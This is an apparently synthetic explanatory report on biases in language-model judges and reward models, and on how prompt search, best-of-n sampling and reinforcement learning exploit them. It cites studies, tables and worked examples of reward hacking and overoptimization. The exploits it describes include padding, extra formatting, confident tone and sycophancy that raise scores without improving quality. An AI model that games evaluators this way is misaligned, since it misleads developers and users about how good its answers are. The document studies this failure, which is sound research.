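# Language-model judge biases exploited by prompt optimization and by reinforcement learning

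## What are judge biases, and how can a prompt or a trained policy exploit them?

Language models do much of the scoring of other language models. To find out whether a new chatbot answers better than the old one, a developer can pay people to compare the two or have a strong language model judge them for a fraction of the money. The developer can then change the chatbot to raise its scores. This goes wrong when the judge has a bias, meaning that a feature that does not make an answer better, such as padding or a bulleted layout, systematically affects the answer's score. An optimizer that uses only the score treats an increase caused by bias the same as one caused by a better answer.

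Two common ways to raise a judge's score are prompt optimization and reinforcement learning. Prompt optimization, also called prompt search, rewrites the answering model's instructions but leaves its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged, while reinforcement learning changes the weights. In both cases, researchers call the answering model the policy.

### How an evaluator turns an answer into a reward

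A judge is a general language model prompted to assess answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the formats still in use. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a number. Either prompt can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quadratically with the number of models, while single grades can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but this was measured on ordinary answers that nobody had optimized to score well with GPT-4.

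A reward model does a similar job without written instructions. Developers modify a language model to output a single number, then train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. They usually relate the numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) writes this as P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where s is the reward model's number for an answer and σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. This report uses "evaluator" for both judges and reward models where the difference does not matter.

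In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank sampled answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a training algorithm moves the policy towards answers with higher predicted reward. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes these steps and says that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps them but uses a second language model to produce the preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, in statistical terms, the AI's comparison probability replaces the human one, and the important question is then how much the AI's bias affects what the policy learns.

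A language-model judge can supply the reward for training in two ways, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tests both. In the first, a prompted model reads each pair of answers in both orders, because many judges favor one position. The two readings are averaged into a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, and a reward model trains on these labels. The second, direct RLAIF, works without a reward model. The prompted model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Human raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained this way to those of its starting point 74% of the time, so the method works. But whatever the judge overvalues also goes directly into the reward, since there is no separate reward model to blur it or add its own errors.

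### One round of each method

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes ProTeGi, a prompt-search method that imitates numerical training in plain text. Each round runs the current prompt on a small batch of examples and collects the failures. A language model reads a few of these failures and writes down what in the prompt might have caused them. The paper calls these criticisms "gradients". The model then edits the prompt to fix the fault and, in a separate request, paraphrases the edited version. To avoid testing every candidate on all the data, ProTeGi uses a bandit procedure (a way of finding the best of several options in few trials) to estimate which ones to keep. The original experiments used batches of 64 examples, kept four prompts per round, and ran for six rounds.

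Pryzant and colleagues used their method on classification, where a prediction is right or wrong. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to open questions from Swiss law exams, with a judge scoring each policy's answers from 0 to 1 against a rubric. Because these answers were not simply right or wrong, they counted an answer as a failure if it scored below the original prompt's answer. After six rounds, the judge's scores on unseen questions rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100 across four policies and two judges. All of these scores come from language-model judges, so the gain may reflect better legal analysis, a closer fit to the judge, or both. Prompts tuned on one judge, Qwen3-32B, also raised scores from the other, DeepSeek-V3, which makes a quirk of a single judge a less likely explanation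 but doesn't rule out a bias that both share.

GEPA, a newer method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keeps a growing pool of prompts. An iteration goes like this:

1. Draw one candidate from the pool and run it on a minibatch of tasks.
2. Record the score of each attempt together with any text that the evaluation produced, such as a compiler error or a failed rubric item.
3. Give the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the text to a language model, which writes a revised prompt.
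4. Run the revision on the same minibatch. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.

The draw in the first step favours variety. GEPA finds the prompts that hold the top score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and chooses among the rest in proportion to the number of tasks on which they lead. A prompt that is excellent on a few odd tasks and mediocre elsewhere can therefore still become a parent. In one system from the GEPA paper, a prompt started as a single line asking for a search query and ended as a page of advice on what the first search tends to miss, including an example about the population of Madeira. Where a judge does the scoring, the text in the second step could include the judge's explanation of its score, so a bias might influence the search through the explanation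 as well as the score.

Neither kind of prompt search changes the model's weights. Whatever the search found is in a prompt that anyone can read, and deleting that prompt restores the old behaviour.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to one question, say sixteen, the evaluator scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If five of the sixteen have bullet points and the evaluator overvalues bullet points, the selected answer will have them more often than five times in sixteen. The policy stays the same from one question to the next, and best-of-n can return only answers that the policy could already write. Exploits found through prompt search, best-of-n or repeated revision of an answer are inference-time exploits, because they need no change to the weights.

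A reinforcement-learning update also starts with sampled answers and scores, but it uses the scores to change the policy. REINFORCE, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues used, compares each answer's reward with a baseline, roughly the reward to expect on that question. It then shifts the weights so that answers above the baseline become more probable and answers below it less probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If bulleted answers beat the baseline more often than others, bullets become more likely on other questions too, because the policy uses the same weights for every question.

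The change also compounds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement-learning step modifies the policy left by the previous step. The next batch contains more bullets, so the next update has more examples of them to learn from. A behaviour's onset is the step at which it first appears in at least half of the sampled answers. The learned behaviour is not written down as text, and to remove it a developer has to train further or go back to an older copy of the weights. A reward model may meanwhile become less reliable, because it learned from the initial policy's answers and now has to score answers unlike them. Lee and colleagues describe this as the reward model going "stale".

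### A bias, an exploit and overoptimization

Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10 and adds half a point to any answer that contains bullet points. A policy writes two equally accurate and complete answers to the same question, one as a paragraph and the other as a bulleted list. Both deserve a 7, but the judge gives the paragraph 7 and the list 7.5. The half point is the bias, and it exists whether or not anyone optimizes a prompt or policy for the judge's score.

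Suppose we optimize a policy that initially writes only paragraphs. For half of its questions, a list would serve the reader equally well. The policy switches to lists for those questions, and its average score from the evaluator, called the proxy score, rises from 7 to 7.25. Its true quality, as an independent check would measure it, stays at 7. The switch is an exploit, which is a behaviour that raises the evaluator's score without a matching gain in quality.

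The other half of the questions call for a connected argument, and breaking it into bullets lowers quality by 0.3 points, from 7 to 6.7. The judge's score reflects the full loss, but the 0.5-point bonus for bullets raises it to 7.2, so the policy switches to bullets there too. In this last stretch, the average proxy score rises to 7.35 while true quality falls to 6.85, which is overoptimization. The judge in this example is good in every other respect, but the policy still gets a higher score wherever bullets lower quality by less than the bonus.

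Gao and colleagues produced this pattern experimentally. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the ground truth and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As best-of-n or reinforcement learning raised a proxy's score, the larger model's score rose and then fell. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the same danger in a newer set-up with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in, and adds that true performance may level off rather than fall.

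### Five biases, and how to measure them

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity, formatting and sycophancy among the surface features that policies amplify most often. The comparison below covers these three, along with confident tone and self-preference.

A judge with length bias scores a longer answer higher even when the extra length adds no content. Formatting bias gives the same kind of unearned credit for headings, bold type and lists. A bias towards confident tone favors an answer that says "undoubtedly" over one that says "probably", even when neither has better grounds. Sycophancy bias rewards agreement with the user, so if a user claims that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, the judge prefers an answer that praises the claim to one that corrects it. A judge with self-preference scores its own text, or text that resembles it, above equally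 good text from elsewhere.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "bias" for cases in which the verdict systematically follows an irrelevant feature while the quality of the answer stays fixed. It classes a plain mistake, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, as a judgment error, so this list excludes such mistakes.

A judge's bias can be measured by editing one feature of an answer, holding the content fixed, and checking whether the score changes. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 using a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer higher 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. All three judges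 correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

However, a language model that rewrites an answer to make it longer may also tidy its grammar, and the evaluator could be responding to the grammar. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote every answer to exaggerate the feature, rewrote the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, so that the rewriter's habits affect both sides. They also had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Evaluators chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

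The preference for structure is probably the least alarming of these results, although its figure looks the most alarming. People liked the structured versions too, and the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. A skewed preference is a bias only to the extent that the feature adds nothing for the reader.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a similar test on five judges, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. His score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the feature minus the share in which it picks the other, so it runs from −1 to +1. For markdown formatting against plain prose with the same content, scores ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators preferred markdown in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, compared with 73–97% for four of the five judges. For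 length, the judges differed even in which version they preferred. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer. These numbers are rough, since the test used 50 original pairs per bias and two annotators, but the differences between judges are large enough to take seriously. They give an optimizer a reason to pad its answers when the judge is Llama, though with Claude Sonnet 4 it may do slightly better by shortening them.

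Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, removed the feature from the preferred answer and added it to the other. They then counted how many of an evaluator's originally correct verdicts became wrong. This test is harder than the others because the bias has to outweigh a real difference in quality, rather than decide between equally good answers.

| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Sycophancy |
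|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (judge) | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini (judge) | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet (judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

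*Share of originally correct verdicts that turned wrong after the edit, from Zhou and colleagues.*

The two reward models in the table were equally accurate on the unedited pairs, at about 83%, but across all the biases tested, the edits turned one model's correct verdicts into wrong ones twice as often as the other's. Accuracy on unedited pairs is therefore a poor guide to how easily a policy could exploit an evaluator.

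Some verdicts in the test flip for no particular reason, which raises the percentages. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, Claude-3.7-Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its row probably mixes bias with instability. Zhou and colleagues also kept an edited pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice. This filter will have removed pairs in which formatting swayed Gemini, which had the strongest preference for markdown in Soumik's test, so the formatting column may well be too low.

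Self-preference is hard to test this way because no single feature can be added or removed. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They drew no conclusion because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text, reports higher average scores for a judge's own outputs, as well as a preference for wordier but equivalent answers. Averages like these don't show how much of the gap is due to quality.

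### From a measured bias to an exploit

All of these measurements use answers that a researcher edited for the test. A policy optimized to score well may never produce anything like them. For example, the repetitive list succeeded 91.3% of the time, but if a policy never repeats its lists, best-of-n cannot select such an answer and reinforcement learning cannot reward one. Prompt search would find this exploit only if the model that rewrites the prompts happened to write an instruction to repeat lists.

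A strong judge bias can also produce little change during optimization. A policy that already formats every answer in markdown receives the full formatting bonus from the start, so it has nothing more to gain from that bias. A half-point bonus for bullets may go unused for a long time if correcting factual errors earns two points and is just as easy.

A measured bias shows that a judge could be exploited. Whether an optimizer will exploit the bias depends on what the policy already writes, what else would raise the score, and which optimization method is used and for how long. Finding out requires optimizing against the judge and checking the quality of the answers by other means.

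## Should prompt search and reinforcement learning find the same exploits in principle?

Prompt search, best-of-n and reinforcement learning all optimize the same score, so we might expect them to find the same flaws in the evaluator. The mathematics supports this for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it describes an ideal optimizer, which a real training run may never come close to. It is much less informative about prompt search.

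### Why the exploits should match

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. The number β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out which policy a perfect optimizer would settle on:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

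Here π₀(y) is the original policy's probability of writing answer y, r(y) is the evaluator's score for that answer, and Z scales the probabilities to add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

The judge from the earlier example adds half a point for bullet points. Suppose a policy uses bullets in 20% of its answers to some question, and all the answers are equally good. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by exp(0.5/0.5), about 2.7, and the share of bulleted answers rises to 40%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 148 and the share rises to 97%. Half a point for correcting an error would multiply the odds of a corrected answer by the same amount.

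Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect evaluator. If the evaluator is biased, even a tiny bonus from that bias can decide which of several equally good answers the policy gives every time.

Best-of-n also favours high-scoring answers. In the bullet example, the chance that sixteen draws contain no bulleted answer is 0.8 to the power 16, or 3%, so best-of-16 returns a bulleted answer 97% of the time, about the same as reinforcement learning with β = 0.1. More generally, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n returns answer y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

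This expression depends only on the ranking of the answers. If the bonus for bullets were 0.05 points instead of 0.5, best-of-16 would still return a bulleted answer 97% of the time, because any bonus breaks a tie. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 would raise the share of bulleted answers only from 20% to about 22%. A small, consistent bias can therefore affect best-of-n more than a policy trained with a strong penalty.

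The usual formula for how far best-of-n moves the policy, measured in KL divergence, is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. In the bullet example, the true divergence at n = 16 is about 1.44 nats.

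The expression is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n draws. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With sixteen draws and no answer more likely than one in 100,000, the error is below 0.005 nats, so 1.84 is probably close to the true value for long free-text answers.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the text is generated. In numerical trials with random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two solutions stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same question for text generated by a Markov chain, which is closer to real language because each symbol depends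 on the ones before it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which gets even closer to the reweighting formula by randomizing the number of draws. It takes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of further draws, then keeps the highest scorer. When the evaluator's scores are uniformly distributed, it reaches any given average score at a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy's. Selection can thus reproduce the end point of penalized reinforcement learning almost exactly, without training.

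Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the reweighting formula on real text. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions from a fixed policy and applied both methods to the same pool. Under both, the best achievable true quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the evaluator's training data. For their smallest evaluator, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under reweighting. But they never trained a policy, so the match applies only to two ways of choosing from a fixed pool.

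Prompt search has no comparable formula, but a simpler argument applies to it. If the evaluator overrates long answers, an instruction to elaborate raises the score, and a search that tries such an instruction will keep it.

### Why they might differ

The reweighting formula describes the policy a perfect optimizer would reach, but not how to reach it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model's weights may not be able to represent this ideal policy. In practice, each method has its own limits on which answers it can produce.

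Best-of-n can return only what the policy writes in n attempts. Prompt search does not have this limit, because an instruction can make the policy regularly produce an answer that it would almost never produce under the original prompt. For example, a search could tell the policy to open every legal answer by restating the grading rubric, which might not happen once in 10,000 samples from the original prompt. But a person or a program has to come up with the instruction, and the fixed model has to be able to follow it. An exploit that depends on subtle patterns in word choice that differ between topics would be hard to express as an instruction.

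Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to describe the exploit. Like best-of-n sampling, it can work only with answers that the policy writes, but its updates compound. Suppose 1% of answers show some exploit. If the evaluator always ranks the exploit first, best-of-16 returns it about 15% of the time, and this rate does not rise over successive questions. If each training step instead raises the odds of the exploit by 5%, it appears in about 57% of answers after 100 steps. A much rarer exploit may never come up in the training samples, and a later section works out how rare it would have to be.

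Training can make an exploit frequent even if nobody would ever have seen it before. The exploit was always possible, because a language model with ordinary sampling gives every finite text some positive probability. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) corrects the occasional claim that training can create behaviour that was impossible before.

### Reach, distance and the location of the flaw

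Wahi puts weight changes, selection among answers and prompt changes into one framework. Each method can produce a certain set of policies within a given budget. A policy's gap is its average proxy score minus its average true quality, with both on the same scale. We can then compare the methods by the largest gap in each set.

If method B can produce every policy that method A can, the largest gap available to B is at least as large as the largest available to A. To call reinforcement learning more exploitable than prompt search on this basis, someone would have to show that changing the weights can reproduce the effect of every prompt under comparison. Training all the weights of a large model might achieve this, but training a small add-on might not. Even then, the result concerns only the worst policy available to each method, and a good prompt search could still find a severe exploit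 long before a poor training run does.

The method that can move furthest from the original policy does not always exploit the evaluator most. Wahi gives an example with three worthless outputs, the second of which the evaluator wrongly scores 1. The original policy picks each output a third of the time, so its gap is 0.33. Method A can move to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL divergence of 0.280, but this makes the overrated output rarer, so the largest gap it can reach is still the original 0.33. Method B can move only to 33%, 40% and 27%, a KL divergence of 0.013, but this raises its gap to 0.40.

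If the evaluator's error varies within a range of width M, then moving a KL divergence of d changes the gap by at most M√(d/2). This bound is useful for small moves. At 0.02 nats, it limits the change to a tenth of the range. At 2 nats, it equals the whole range, which the change could never exceed anyway. Best-of-16 moves up to 1.84 nats, so its bound is nearly the whole range, or 0.48 points for the judge with the half-point bonus.

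A larger example shows what happens when the flaw moves. It has five possible outputs and two flawed scores.

| Output | Original probability | True quality | Score A | Score B | Prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

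*The five-output example, from Wahi.*

Score A is too high for two rare, poor outputs, d and e. Score B is nearly accurate for every output except a, which is worthless and already the most common output. The original policy's average true quality is 0.31.

The example models reinforcement learning with the reweighting formula, as 1/β rises from 0 to 20, and best-of-n with its exact distribution for up to 4,096 draws. It models prompt search as a tilt of the probabilities along one fixed direction, given in the last column, with a strength of at most 2. Real prompts have less regular effects, but the tilt reflects how an instruction changes the probabilities of many outputs together.

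With score A, reweighting raises true quality to about 0.67, but quality then falls to 0.40. Best-of-n reaches 0.68 at eight draws, drops to 0.63 at sixteen, and approaches 0.10 as it comes to select output e almost every time. The prompt stand-in finishes at 0.60, so it looks like the safe choice.

With score B, true quality falls from the start under both reweighting and best-of-n. The prompt stand-in can also reach this flaw. At its strongest setting, its proxy score is 0.87 but its true quality is 0.04.

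The prompt stand-in looks safe under score A mostly because of where its limit was set. Raising its maximum strength from 2 to 4 in the same formulas lowers its true quality to 0.40, the same final value as reweighting. The example does show that the ranking of the methods depends on whether the evaluator's errors lie among common or rare outputs. All these numbers are calculated exactly from invented outputs, and Wahi reports no new language-model experiments.

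### Equal KL does not mean equal optimization

The classic comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used GPT-3-generation models and a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

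They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. Two different curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy. The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes the damage that builds up with distance. The damage term grows linearly with d for best-of-n but only logarithmically for reinforcement learning, so the gold score turns down later and more gently under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

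At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning has overoptimized less than best-of-n, but it has also optimized less, so the curves don't show that it is more robust. It used far more KL than best-of-n to gain the same amount of score, and its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. KL can increase without any change in proxy score or true quality, as when a policy drifts into British spelling. A well-aimed change can also raise the score a lot while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard two different methods have optimized.

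Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when true quality was plotted against proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to match best-of-n's true quality, but later reached a higher peak. This fits the idea that both methods exploit similar flaws, but the evidence is indirect. Two policies can lose the same amount of true quality for different reasons, and an average score doesn't show whether one became wordy while the other became overconfident.

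The reinforcement-learning curve may not be specific to reinforcement learning either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For these methods, it predicted GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. The shape of an overoptimization curve is therefore weak evidence about what the policy has learned to exploit.

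Adding a KL penalty did not change the true quality reached at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### When drawing more answers must make things worse

A biased evaluator doesn't always lead to overoptimization. Suppose its error is unrelated to quality, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Gao and colleagues show that true quality then rises by half a point, on average, for each extra point of proxy score. For true quality to fall, the error has to grow or behave differently among the answers that optimization selects. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the evaluator's training data but stop being better at lengths outside that data.

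Khalaf and colleagues study best-of-n and similar methods, where one setting, such as the number of draws, controls how strongly selection favours high proxy scores. They look for the exact conditions under which stronger selection raises or lowers true quality. To do this, they rank answers by proxy score and ask how true quality changes along the ranking. If true quality rises with the score at both ends of the ranking, stronger selection keeps improving the chosen answer, and if it falls at both ends, stronger selection keeps making the chosen answer worse. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the chosen answer first improves and then gets worse as selection strengthens. The reverse pattern makes the chosen answer get worse before it improves.

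As n grows, best-of-n returns answers from a smaller and smaller fraction at the top of the evaluator's ranking. If higher-scoring answers within that fraction have lower quality, enough draws must eventually lower true quality, even when the evaluator is right about every other answer.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that any bounded measure of true quality has at most one turning point. This is too general. Suppose true quality is 1 for answers below the 70th percentile of proxy score, 0 from there to the 99th, 1 again up to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. Average true quality is then 0.71 for a single draw, 0.12 for best-of-10, 0.92 for best-of-300 and practically 0 for best-of-100,000, so there are two turning points. The theorem and the four patterns hold when true quality changes direction at most once as proxy score rises. That may be true of an average over many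 questions, but it can fail for a single one. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the selected answer was a sponge, which had a high gold score. At n = 100 it was a muddled definition of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a higher gold score than the sponge.

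The turning point can also lie below one draw. Since at least one answer must be drawn, every additional draw then lowers true quality. This happens with Score B in the five-output example, where best-of-2 cuts true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and corrupted the proxy only at the top of the ranking, so that higher scores there went with lower quality. Best-of-n overoptimized even when this affected just the top 5% of answers. A softer rule, which picks at random but favors higher-scoring answers, achieved about 10% more true quality from around 50 draws onwards. In a more realistic test with small trained reward models, some evaluators' scores conflicted with true quality from the start, and the best policy was the original one. The softer rule needs tuning, and the tuning method needs some true-quality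 scores, so it can't help a developer who has only the flawed evaluator.

### Why an edit limit is no substitute for a KL penalty

A developer using prompt search can limit the length of the prompt or the number of edits per round. Like a KL penalty, this keeps changes small, but it limits the text of the instructions rather than the change in the answers.

The length of a prompt edit can be a poor guide to how far it moves the policy. Suppose a policy uses bullet points in 1% of its answers, and adding the words "Always use bullet points" raises this to 99%. That edit moves the policy by at least 4.5 nats of KL divergence, which is more than best-of-200 sampling can. A page of advice that the model was already following might move it by almost nothing. Wahi notes that a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but gives no useful estimate of how far any of them can shift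 the answers.

Edit limits also constrain the prompt only loosely, because a single edit may replace a whole block of text and a limit per round allows large changes to accumulate over many rounds. They are still useful, since a short change is easier for a person to review and has less room for material copied from the test questions. But to get a limit even roughly comparable to the one KL provides, a developer has to measure how the answers change, for instance on a separate set of questions. The developer may be unable to compute an exact KL divergence if the model runs on someone else's servers and its probabilities are hidden.

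The same problem affects systems that combine the methods. If a developer optimizes a prompt and then applies best-of-16 to the answers, the 1.84-nat limit applies to the KL divergence from the policy with the new prompt. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so even knowing the divergence caused by the prompt change would not give a limit on the total divergence from the original policy.

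## How does each method exploit a preference for length and formatting?

Prompts can change length and formatting more directly than other features. Asking for detail lengthens nearly every answer a capable model gives, so adding one sentence to the prompt is enough to show how much a judge's length bias raises scores. Reinforcement learning involves no such request, so the policy has to learn from the scores that longer answers score higher, which it usually does.

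### One sentence in the prompt

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested six models under three prompts: the ordinary one, one for as much detail as possible, and one for the shortest answer that still contained all the necessary information.

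| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Concise | Concise, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 41.9 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 15.8 | 30.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 9.2 | 19.3 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
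| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

*Win rates in percent, before and after a correction for length, from Dubois and colleagues.*

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with its ordinary prompt is 50% because it is compared with itself. With the same weights, the rate fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 (0613) were level under the ordinary prompt, but asking Claude for detail would have put it almost nine points ahead. Alpaca 7B, the weakest model, gained only 0.3 points from the same request.

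Some of this movement may be justified, because a detailed answer can be more useful and a concise one can leave things out. To estimate how much of it came from length alone, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than GPT-4 Turbo's, and how difficult the instruction was. The length term levels off, so each further paragraph has less effect. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates.

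The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41.4 points to 9.7 and Mixtral's from 10.9 to less than one, but GPT-4 (0613)'s only from 13.8 to 12.2. Either that model's longer answers were better, or the regression didn't remove all of the bias. The corrected rankings matched human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, slightly better than the uncorrected ones (a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94), so at least some of the credit that the correction removed was probably undeserved.

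A policy can also exploit the length-corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction raised this set's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short answers. Constraining the length term lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

### Searching for a better style

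Dubois and colleagues chose their two instructions by hand. In the legal experiment described earlier, Elganayni and colleagues ran a prompt search, and all the improved answers they examined were longer than the originals. The judges sometimes mentioned the verbosity but did not lower scores for it. However, the best prompts contained instructions for methodical legal reasoning rather than for padding or a new layout. The answers restated the relevant facts, identified the applicable provisions and worked through them in the order that law schools in the German tradition teach. Much of the extra length may therefore have come from better legal analysis.

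Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, tried to keep an answer's content fixed and search only over its style. Their program can make eight kinds of edit, including adding words, markdown or emoji. In each of 25 rounds, it takes one of the three best versions so far, chooses an edit, has a helper model apply it and sends the result to the judge. A bandit algorithm learns from the score changes which edits to try next. The judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

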